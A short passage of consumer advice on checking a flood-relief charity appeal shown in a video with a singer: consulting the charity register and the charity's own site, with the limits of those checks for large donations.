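If the charity is not on the register, the fund may be a fraud or a group of neighbours who started collecting that morning. The viewer cannot tell which within a minute, but can give to a registered charity helping the same flood victims. If the charity is real but its site does not mention the singer, the video may be fake or the site out of date. The viewer can still give through the site, because the money will reach the charity either way.

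The check fails if fraudsters have registered a sham charity or taken over a real one's website. A donor planning to give a large sum should therefore also read the charity's accounts and ring it the next day.
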